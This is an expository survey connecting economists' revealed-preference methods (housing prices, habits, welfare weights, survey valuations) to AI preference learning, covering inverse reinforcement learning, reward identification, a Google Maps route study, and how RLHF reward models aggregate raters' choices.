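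A mistaken choice can still reveal what someone values if the analyst knows the mistake. Dividing the $10,000 discount by the ten units that buyers knew about gives the correct value of $1,000 per unit. Hausman and Stolper therefore want researchers to include beliefs explicitly in their models, but sales records don't show what buyers believed.

### What the buyer expected and was used to

A house buyer also pays for the air she expects in future years. Suppose a family plans to live in a house for five years and values each unit of clean air at $1,000 a year. The house has one more unit than the house next door, but the family expects this advantage to shrink by a fifth every year. Over five years it expects 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36 extra units, so, leaving aside interest and resale, it will pay about $3,360 more for the house. An analyst who assumes the advantage stays constant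 will divide that by five and get $672 a year, which is a third too low. If the family expected the advantage to grow by a tenth every year, the same method would give $1,221, which is too high.

Bishop and Murphy showed in 2018 how to convert a price slope into willingness to pay when buyers look ahead. In this example, the analyst should divide by the 3.36 units the family expected. The older remedy is to average the amenity over several years. Using rents avoids part of the problem because tenants pay mostly for current conditions, but a tenant on a short lease has less reason to learn about the area.

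The correction can make the estimate worse if buyers don't expect the amenity to change. A family that expected the advantage to last would pay $5,000 for it, and dividing by 3.36 would give $1,487 a year instead of the true $1,000. The analyst therefore needs to know what buyers expected as well as how the amenity usually changes.

Habits cause a related problem with things people buy repeatedly. In *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (Auer, 2026), the price a shopper pays for an attribute such as sugar has two parts:

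price of one more gram = its value now + its discounted effect on later enjoyment

Suppose a shopper pays 10 cents for an extra gram of sugar. If eating it reduces her enjoyment of tomorrow's sugar by 4 cents' worth, the gram must be worth 14 cents to her now. If it instead adds 4 cents' worth to her later enjoyment by strengthening a craving, it is worth only 6 cents now. The usual static method gives 10 cents in both cases. It can also mispredict the effect of a temporary sugar tax. Under the static model, people return to their old diet when the tax ends, but people who have lost some of their craving may keep eating less.

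Auer's test checks whether any set of attribute prices could explain a household's purchases. A household fails if no attribute prices can account for the product prices it paid, for instance because it bought two cereals with identical contents at different prices. It also fails if its choices are inconsistent even at attribute prices that do fit. In data on cereal purchases, many households failed for the first reason, though often by small dollar amounts. Where the prices did fit, allowing for habits made the choices more consistent.

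Some of that improvement is automatic, because the static model is a special case of the model with habits. Stockpiling can also look like habit, since a household with a full cupboard buys less the next week. The test usually gives only a range for the effect on later enjoyment, so it is more useful for showing that a static value may mislead than for providing a replacement.

### Whose dollars count

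Suppose a city has to put a bus depot next to one of two people. Both would pay to keep it away.

| | Richer person | Poorer person |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $200,000 | $25,000 |
| Would pay to avoid the depot | $2,000 | $500 |
| Payment as a share of income | 1% | 2% |
| Weight on each dollar | 0.25 | 2 |
| Weighted payment | $500 | $1,000 |

Adding up the dollars each person would pay to avoid the depot favours putting it next to the poorer person, even though she would give up twice as large a share of her income. Any official who adds up estimates of willingness to pay likewise gives more weight to what richer people want, because they can offer more money for it.

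Distributional weights correct for this by counting a dollar for more when it goes to someone with less money:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

The table uses a reference income of $50,000 and sets η to 1, where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. A dollar then matters eight times as much to the poorer person. If η is 1.3, the figure in the British Treasury's guidance, a dollar matters about 15 times as much. The US government suggested 1.4 in 2023 guidance that it withdrew in 2025. In this example, the weights change the decision whenever η is above two-thirds.

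The main objection to weights is that cash is a better way to help the poor. The city could put the depot next to the poorer person and have the richer one pay her $1,000. Both would then be better off than if the depot went next to the richer person with no payment. But governments often don't arrange this compensation, and without it the poorer person loses. A harder objection to answer is that choices between houses don't show how much a dollar matters to one person compared with another, so the analyst has to take η from other evidence or from an ethical judgement. Using no weights still involves such a judgement, because it amounts to setting η to zero.

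### Choosing from duty or by mistake

Suppose a woman pays $40,000 more for a house near her ailing father than a house she likes just as much elsewhere would have cost. A revealed preference analyst would conclude that living near him is worth at least $40,000 to her. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two reasons for such a choice. She may feel better when her father is well looked after, which Sen called sympathy. Or she may expect to be less happy near him and move anyway because she thinks she ought to, which he called commitment. The sale looks the same in both cases, but if she acts from commitment, her choice doesn't show what makes her better off.

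If an economist treated duty as one more taste and added it to the daughter's utility function, the function would predict her choices but would no longer measure how well her life goes. A city that used it to judge a housing scheme would count a $40,000 benefit for every daughter who moved closer to a parent, including those who expected to be less happy.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts this separation. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which ranks options by everything the person thinks matters, including duty, so the woman does prefer the house near her father. But her preference is evidence about her welfare only if she is choosing for her own benefit, knows the facts and judges well. By this standard, house sales are reasonable evidence of what a quiet bedroom is worth to well-informed buyers, and weaker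 evidence of how much people gain from living near elderly parents.

Someone has to decide when those conditions hold, and an official could use that power to dismiss any choice he disliked. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), tried to leave less room for such judgements by keeping choice as the standard. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $6,000 for a quieter street if she sees the quiet house first, but only $4,000 if she sees the noisy one first. By this rule, buying quiet makes her better off at $3,500 and worse off at $7,000. Between $4,000 and $6,000, the rule doesn't rank the two options, because her choice depends on which house she sees first.

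Bernheim and Rangel also discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way and step in front of a car. But deciding which choices to discard requires some of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid, and people's choices may vary so much that the range is too wide to be useful. The rule doesn't solve Sen's problem either, because it counts the woman as better off in the house near her father if she would choose it however the agent presented it.

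### Asking people directly

Researchers could instead ask people what they value. Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that observed choices are not automatically better evidence than survey answers. Their main example is the value of a longer life. Estimates from wages depend on workers judging tiny changes in the risk of death, which people do badly. People may also believe that life is priceless and still fail to wear a seatbelt.

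Researchers gave Americans pairs of short biographies covering a whole life, including work, family, hobbies and death, and asked "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They started from 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. Randomizing income and age at death removes the usual source of omitted-variable bias, but readers may still have imagined other differences, such as a happier marriage in the richer life.

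Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time, as if they had answered at random about 30% of the time. Allowing for this noise, the researchers estimated that on average 80% of people truly preferred the same life in a pair. Random answers weaken the measured effects of income and longevity by the same proportion, so they don't bias the rate at which people trade one for the other.

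The standard worry about hypothetical questions is that people don't have to act on their answers. In a 2005 review of 28 studies, James Murphy and co-authors found that the median ratio of what people said they would pay to what they actually paid was 1.35. In the life stories, people may have played down income because caring about money seems shallow. Unlike random answers, this would raise the apparent value of a longer life. The order of the two stories also affected people's choices. The public registration of a companion study, *Living Large or Long* (Chandra, 2025), lists tests of whether the choices reflect real preferences.

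In another survey, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025, *For Shorter or Poorer*) questioned 20,000 people in seven countries. The average and median answers both implied that people would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. These answers were hypothetical too, but it is hard to see how anyone could observe that choice in a market.

Abdel Haq and colleagues also gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Its choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because they were less noisy. When the model reasoned before answering, its predictions improved but, as with house prices, the estimate of value got worse. Its choices then implied a value of longevity relative to income more than twice the human one. When it answered immediately, the value was about 45% higher than the human one, a gap that could be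 due to chance.

### Are preferences the right target for AI?

AI researchers disagree about whether to align AI with people's preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the "preferentist" approach, in which developers model people as roughly maximizing a utility function and build AI systems to satisfy it. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often when asked. A person may choose one AI answer because it is more honest and another because it is kinder, but the usual data record only which answer she chose.

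They also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in nursing, and still be unable to rank them if the nursing job pays $500 more. The two careers can't be equal in value to her, because the extra $500 would then make her prefer nursing. The logit rule can't represent this, because it treats options chosen equally often as equally valuable.

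Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. The developer would then treat a person's judgement that an answer is honest as evidence about honesty rather than about the person's overall preferences.

To see how common the preferentist approach is, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. The sample probably exaggerates the dominance of preferences, because they found the papers by searching for work that cited four well-known articles, at least three of which are about training AI on human feedback. The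 readers agreed with each other about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences, but much less often on subtler questions, such as whether it treated values as fixed or changing (51%).

Defenders of preferences can reply that the critics define them too narrowly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. This is close to Daniel Hausman's total evaluation, and it includes honesty, duty and concern for others. But the broader the definition, the less a single choice between two AI answers can show about a person's preferences. Russell's definition also doesn't help the person who can't rank music against nursing.

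The other main defence is that ignoring people's preferences means letting someone else decide what is good for them. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that a person's own preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good for her. He meant the preferences she would have if she knew the facts and reasoned carefully, so his view allows for mistakes like those of the airport buyers. Negotiated standards don't make preferences irrelevant either, since people would presumably draw on their preferences when deciding which standards to accept. But when adding up what everyone wants, Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism or envy, and the reason for excluding them can't simply be that people prefer it.

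## Inverse reinforcement learning as the same inference problem

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from a whole series of choices, such as the turns a driver makes on her way to work, where each turn determines which turns she can make next. Most of the choices that economists studied in housing and job markets were single ones, like which house to buy.

It describes the driver's situation in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is where she is, such as a particular stretch of road, and the actions are what she can do there, such as turning left. Transition probabilities give the chance that each action leads to each possible next state. The reward function assigns a number to every action in every state, positive if she likes it and negative if she dislikes it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a computer learns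 by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for computer scientists as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But people often act differently in the same state. If a driver takes one road on Monday and another on Tuesday, a model in which she always takes the single best road can't explain both trips.

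Economists had already met this difficulty in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe decisions that affect later options. A well-known example is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. Both fields responded by modeling choices as probabilistic and arrived at the same formula.

### One formula from two assumptions

Let Q(a) be the reward from taking action a in the current state plus the value the person can expect afterwards. Let S be the sum of exp(Q(b)) over all available actions b. The economists' derivation gives each action a hidden shock e(a), as in the static logit model. The machine learning derivation instead adds entropy to the person's reward. Entropy measures how unpredictable her behaviour is, and is zero if she always does the same thing.

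| | Economics: hidden shocks | Machine learning: entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Takes the action with the highest Q(a) + e(a) | Picks probabilities π(a) to maximize the sum of π(a) × Q(a), plus entropy |
| Definition | The chance that e(a) is below x is exp(−exp(−x)) | Entropy = −[sum of π(a) × log π(a)] |
| Working | The chance that a wins is ∫ exp(Q(a) − x) × exp(−S × exp(−x)) dx, over all x | At the maximum, Q(a) − log π(a) is the same for every action |
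| Probability of choosing a | exp(Q(a)) / S | exp(Q(a)) / S |
| Expected value of being in the state | log(S) + 0.577 | log(S) |

The 0.577 is the average of the shocks, and it disappears if the analyst shifts them to have an average of zero. The value of an action then follows the same equation in both fields:

Q(state, action) = reward + β × expected log(S) in the next state

Here β is the discount factor, the weight the person puts on the next period compared with this one. When β is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so a given reward function implies the same choice probabilities in both models.

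Rawat and Rust (2026) set out this equivalence in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields. Kang (2026) proves it in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and notes that records of states and actions cannot distinguish the two models. The equivalence depends on shocks being independent across actions and over time. That assumption fails when a driver has a hidden reason to avoid bumpy roads for the whole trip, such as a sick child in the car.

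### Hidden reasons or random behaviour?

Economists use the shock to represent things that the chooser saw and the analyst did not. Computer scientists usually model the person as choosing at random, with certain probabilities. Both models lead to the same inferred rewards, so Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, consider the difference unimportant, but it can matter a great deal to someone who wants to use those rewards to help the person.

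Suppose a commuter can take a main road or a lakeside road that is five minutes slower. She takes the lakeside road on 27% of mornings. Under the softmax rule, its value to her is 1 unit lower, so each minute costs her 0.2 units. There are at least three explanations for her slower trips:

- She has hidden reasons. On some mornings there is ice on the main road, or she has a parcel to drop off by the lake.
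- She likes variety, which is what the entropy term means if we take it literally.
- She makes mistakes, such as missing the turning.

A navigation app could now choose for her. The table shows how much better or worse off she would be than if she chose for herself, in minutes per trip.

| What the app does | Hidden reasons | Taste for variety | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the main road | 1.6 worse | 1.6 worse | 1.3 better |
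| Picks the lakeside road on a random 27% of mornings | 2.9 worse | No change | No change |

If she takes the lakeside road by mistake, the app saves her five minutes on 27% of mornings, or 1.3 minutes on average. If she has hidden reasons for taking it, the app takes away a choice that is worth log(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.31 units, more to her than always taking the main road. An app that takes each road as often as she does is even more harmful, because it takes the lakeside road on the wrong mornings.

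Many machine learning researchers use the entropy term to select the pattern of behaviour that fits the data while assuming the least beyond them, rather than taking the term literally. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, though they cite work by Matejka and McKay in which entropy represents the cost of learning about the options.

More data can help separate the explanations. If the lakeside trips fall on icy mornings, the analyst can add ice to the model, and some of the apparent randomness will disappear. Asking the same question twice, as in the survey about life stories, also helps, because if the answer changes while the options stay the same, the change is probably noise.

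### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even if the analyst knows the softmax rule is right, she can't recover a unique reward function. Suppose 88% of students choose law school over ordinary work, which is worth 0 to them. Law school and the career that follows must then be worth 2 units together (ignoring discounting). Students might enjoy both law school (+1) and practising law (+1), or they might hate law school (−2) and love practising law (+4). Both explanations predict the same choices, so observing more students won't show which is right.

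The difference matters if conditions change. For example, if the government closed the profession and law graduates ended up in ordinary work, 73% of students would still choose law school under the first explanation, but only 12% under the second.

The general rule is that behaviour stays the same under any change of this form:

new reward = old reward + h(current state) − β × expected h(next state)

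The function h can assign any number to each state. In the example it is 3 for being a qualified lawyer and 0 otherwise, which subtracts 3 from the reward for law school and adds 3 to the reward for practising law. Computer scientists call the added terms reward shaping. Adding the same amount to every reward is a special case. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) established this limit for economists' models in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*. Kang explains that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left if the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the spread of the shocks. The analyst assumes the spread, as in the static logit model.

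An analyst can even use the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward. This fits the data perfectly but treats every choice as if people ignored the future, so it would still predict that 88% of students choose law school after the profession closes. However, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that this reward correctly measures how much better one way of behaving is than another, provided the transition probabilities stay the same.

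### Ways to narrow down the reward

Economists usually assume they know the reward for one reference action in every state, such as replacing the engine in the bus study. Suppose lawyers can quit for ordinary work, and 27% do. Practising law must then be worth 1 unit more than quitting. If the analyst assumes quitting is worth 0, being a lawyer is worth log(exp(1) + exp(0)), or 1.3 units, which leaves 0.7 for law school.

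Kang describes this assumption as a normalization, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can lead to wrong predictions about a changed environment. If quitting feels like failure and is really worth −2, law school must be worth 2.7. An analyst who relied on the assumption would predict that 67% of students would still choose law school after the profession closed, when the true figure is 94%. The assumption is safer when the reference action has a known price or a clear meaning. In a 2026 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee, Sudhir and Wang assumed that readers of serialized fiction get zero reward when they stop reading.

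Observing the same person in different environments can also help. Haoyang Cao and co-authors proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine rewards up to a constant, if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. An analyst could compare students in two countries, one where most law graduates practise and one where few do. But she would have to assume that students in both countries have the same tastes, and comparisons of housing markets have the same weakness.

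Someone who only wants to copy an expert may not need the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even if it never recovers that function. This partly explains why economists and reinforcement learning researchers worry about different things. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts the "inference culture" of economics, where the goal is to understand the world, with the "control culture" of reinforcement learning, where the goal is to act in it.

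But copying can fail when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and co-authors disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A method that had learned to imitate good walking failed completely. A second method, designed to separate the reward from the shaping terms, let the robot develop a new way of crawling. Its theoretical guarantee requires that rewards depend only on the state and that each action has one possible result, conditions that rarely hold for human decisions.

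### Telling goals from mistakes

All of these remedies assume that the analyst knows how people turn their goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into actions, including the person's biases. They proved that every reward function is compatible with any observed behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, a commuter who takes the fastest road may want to arrive early and plan well, or she may want to arrive late and plan as badly as possible.

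Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't work here. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of a computer program that describes them, so the explanation that a commuter wants to be late is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to be early. Other explanations are simpler still, such as that she wants nothing and acts by fixed habit, or that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that any realistic account of human goals and biases is more complicated than these.

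More observations can't solve this problem, because the proof already assumes that the analyst can predict everything the person will do. The analyst has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The economists' premise that a buyer picks the house she likes best is also a normative assumption.

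When people's goal is obvious, an analyst can study their mistakes. Professional tennis players want to win, so Axel Anderson and co-authors (2025) could use players' serve directions to infer their beliefs about their chances. Rawat and Rust report that Anderson's team attributed the players' poor choices to mistaken beliefs. This approach is less useful when the analyst is trying to discover the goal itself.

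### Learning routes from 110 million trips

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning to a real-world problem is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024), which studies how people choose routes. It used a road network with about 200 million states, and trained a model on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million more, all from a two-week period. For car trips worldwide, the route with the highest inferred reward exactly matched the driver's actual route 49.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For mopeds and scooters in nine test cities, the match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

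Allowing for randomness in drivers' choices helped. In the nine cities, three methods that did so each matched about 50% of car trips, while a method that assumes drivers always take the best route matched at most 48.5%.

Most of the improvement came from giving each road segment its own adjustable number, in addition to its recorded attributes. Using a linear formula with only the recorded attributes, the researchers' own method matched 45.5% of car trips in those cities. Adding the segment numbers raised this to 49.3%, and adding a neural network as well raised it to 50.3%. The segment numbers play the same role as unobserved neighbourhood quality in a sorting model. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, so the model learned a large bonus for it that cancelled the error.

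The number learned for a road segment doesn't show why drivers like or avoid it. Barnes and colleagues list the recorded attributes as predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and changes of road name. They mention that travellers also weigh up hills, safety and scenery, but don't list these among the model's inputs. If drivers avoid a street, nobody can tell from the model whether they do so because it is steep, dangerous or ugly. A city planning to install better street lights there could not use the model to predict whether drivers would return. The model also has no learned number for a road that hasn't opened yet.

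Some hidden influences change from day to day. The model used travel times predicted from past traffic, so when a driver left her usual road to avoid a crash, the crash was missing from the model's inputs. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation mode. Many were presumably following its directions, in which case their routes partly reflect what Google Maps recommended.

The researchers also had to make normative assumptions. They removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, which makes sense if those drivers were lost but not if they were out for a pleasant drive. They also required every road segment to have a reward of zero or less, so a scenic road could be penalized less than other roads but could not make a trip more rewarding. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what users really want. They describe their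 results as an improvement in "route quality", but they measured how well the model predicted the routes people took. If a driver missed a better road and the model predicted that she would, the prediction counted as a success.

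## Hidden attributes, mixed raters and wrong option sets in AI reward learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a simpler kind of choice than a driver's route. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict thousands of these picks, then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, r. The two-option logit formula turns scores into predictions:

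P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimizing:

loss = −[sum of log P(the rater's actual pick) over all comparisons]

If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A scores log(3), or about 1.1, more than B.

The score has the same role as measured value in the economists' formula, so the errors that affect housing studies can affect it too. Developers have the full text that the rater read, which is an advantage over a housing analyst, who may have no data on schools. But developers usually have no record of which features of the text mattered to the rater, or of who the rater was.

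### What has to hold before a score measures a preference

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison like a small medical trial. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, the pick is the outcome, and the developer wants to predict the outcome of treatments that nobody has tried. Patterns in the data have a causal meaning if three conditions hold:

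- Each recorded pick is what that rater would choose on seeing that prompt and those answers.
- The texts a rater sees are unrelated to the rater's preferences.
- Every prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing.

No dataset can meet the last condition, because there are too many possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace whole texts with underlying features, such as accuracy, length and tone. These features must cover everything that affects raters' picks, and every combination of them must have some chance of appearing. The second requirement is still hard to meet, because complete answers are rarely short and work-related prompts rarely get informal answers. The features of the prompt matter as well, since people want a summary to be more concise than a story.

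The condition that texts are unrelated to preferences fails when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more technical questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers.

Suppose 80% of experts prefer an answer full of jargon to a plain one, but only 20% of other people do, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the technical prompts and 10% of the everyday ones. The share of raters who pick jargon is then:

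technical prompts: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

everyday prompts: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

A reward model trained on these picks will score jargon higher for technical questions and plain language higher for everyday ones, even though no rater's preference depended on the question. A patient who asks a technical question about her own diagnosis will get jargon, which 80% of people like her don't want. This is omitted-variable bias, and the missing attribute is the rater's expertise.

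### How much accuracy the models lost

In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset of AI answers rated from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters instruction following, and used it to decide which answer won each comparison. They trained each reward model on 15,000 comparisons, giving it only the texts and the winners. The correlation between the two qualities in the training data varied from model to model.

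| Correlation between the two qualities in training | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Accuracy on pairs where the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get from using it. A test on pairs of the same kind would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy falls by less than two points from the top row to the bottom. Conflicting pairs seem to be harder even without correlation, probably because the two answers are closer in overall quality. The fall from 64.5% to 57.8% is therefore the fairest measure of the damage.

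When two qualities move together, few comparisons require a choice between them. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the share of pairs in which the qualities conflict is:

share in conflict = 1/2 − arcsin(correlation) / π

This share is 50% when the correlation is zero, 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9. More data would help here because it would include more of these informative pairs, whereas more house sales don't help an analyst who has no school records.

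A second experiment tested what happens when raters' goals affect their prompts. It used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The people judging helpfulness mostly asked for ordinary assistance, while those judging harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. The original data therefore can't show how someone who cares about helpfulness would judge answers to a provocative prompt. To fill this gap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used artificial labels that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) created for *Distributional Preference Learning*.

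They trained three kinds of model on 30,000 comparisons each. One took the rater's goal as an extra input, and another had a separate output for each goal. The third also had adversarial training, which penalized the network if a second network could predict the rater's goal from the first network's internal representation of the text. The table shows accuracy on mismatched pairs, where the goal did not fit the type of prompt.

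| Training prompts that match the rater's goal | Goal as an input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% (random) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When every prompt matched the rater's goal, the more elaborate designs did no better than the simplest one. The adversarial model gained more than five points when just 10% of prompts were mismatched. Fully randomizing the prompts gave the best results on mismatched pairs and lowered the adversarial model's accuracy on matched pairs only from 68.4% to 66.3%.

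All of these models were small networks that used the fixed internal representations of an older language model, so a larger system would probably score higher throughout. The models were also given each rater's goal, which developers rarely know.

### Asking raters for their reasons

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a rater who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The rater may like large boxes or red ones, and more comparisons between the same boxes won't show which, but a short explanation such as "because it's bigger" would. The paper's method uses such explanations to guide what the reward model learns, and it relied on irrelevant features significantly less than earlier methods did.

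Developers can also try to remove irrelevant features without asking anyone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that filters out features such as length and style, on the assumption that they don't affect the true reward. This assumption is risky because if some users want shorter answers, removing length from the model creates an omitted attribute.

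Written explanations also show that a choice may have little to do with values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with chatbots about values or controversial subjects. Users had explained why they preferred one answer, and a language model sorted their reasons. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% fluency. (An explanation could mention several reasons.) Even in the quarter of cases where the two answers differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4% of explanations mentioned values.

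These figures may understate the role of values, because a user who calls an answer helpful may mean that it took her values seriously. Still, a developer who treats each choice as an endorsement of the values in the chosen answer will often be wrong.

Yao and colleagues recommend asking people about their values directly. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who chose the values that mattered for a question, ranked them and then wrote their own answers. A language model judged that 95.3% of the answers fitted the writer's ranked values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, it judged that 84.5% still fitted, so most answers were compatible with either order. People with different values can also reach the same conclusion. A participant in Singapore who cared mainly about accuracy and another in China who cared mainly about public order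 both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation.

### How training combines raters who disagree

Raters who want different things cause problems for reward learning even when their preferences don't affect which prompts they see. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income. They proved that standard training combines the hidden differences using a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

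The proof is short. When the loss is at its minimum, a small change in the score of answer A makes no difference to it. This happens when the model's predictions for A are right on average:

average share of raters who pick A over each alternative B = average of 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))) over the same alternatives

The left-hand side is A's Borda count, and the right-hand side rises with A's score, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this is exact only under idealized conditions. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to give any answer any score, and randomly drawn pairs.

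The answer with the highest Borda count may not be the one most people prefer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers in 60% of comparisons. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, an average of 70%. Standard training therefore gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A.

That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But if C had not been a candidate, A would have won, so the result depends partly on which other answers the chatbot produced. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

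The result also depends on how developers collect the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and co-authors that standard training does follow the majority's choice if a single rater judges each pair, in which case the majority for each pair is just that one person.

### When a minority cares much more

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families. If the developers train the chatbot on users' choices, it will mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

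An example from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, puts numbers on this problem. Raters compare option 1 with an alternative that is worth 0 to everyone. Option 1 is worth 1 unit to 70% of them and is much worse than the alternative for the other 30%. If the minority loses 10 units, the average value of option 1 is:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3

Under the logit rule, the majority pick option 1 73.1% of the time and the minority almost never do, so option 1 wins 0.7 × 73.1%, or about 51%, of comparisons. Standard training then gives it a positive score.

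| Loss to the 30% | Average value of option 1 | Share of comparisons it wins | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 59% | +0.37 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 55% | +0.19 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51% | +0.05 |
| 1,000 | −299.3 | 51% | +0.05 |

Once the minority rejects option 1 every time, its choices can't reflect any further increase in how much it would lose. Aouad and colleagues also showed, in a case where the differences between answers follow a bell curve, that standard training takes a weighted average of raters' tastes. Each rater's weight is the average over pairs of p × (1 − p), where p is the rater's chance of picking a given answer, so raters with the firmest preferences count least. A rater who is split 50–50 on every pair has a weight of 0.25, while one who is 99% sure every time has a weight of about 0.01.

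Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value of each option from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Standard training ranks options correctly by average value if hidden differences affect every option independently and to the same extent, with no unusual pattern. It goes wrong when people disagree much more about some answers than others, as they do about the Pell Grant.

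Average value is not obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The average also assumes that a unit of value means the same for everyone. The logit rule assigns a large loss to someone who nearly always rejects an option, but she might just read more carefully than the other raters.

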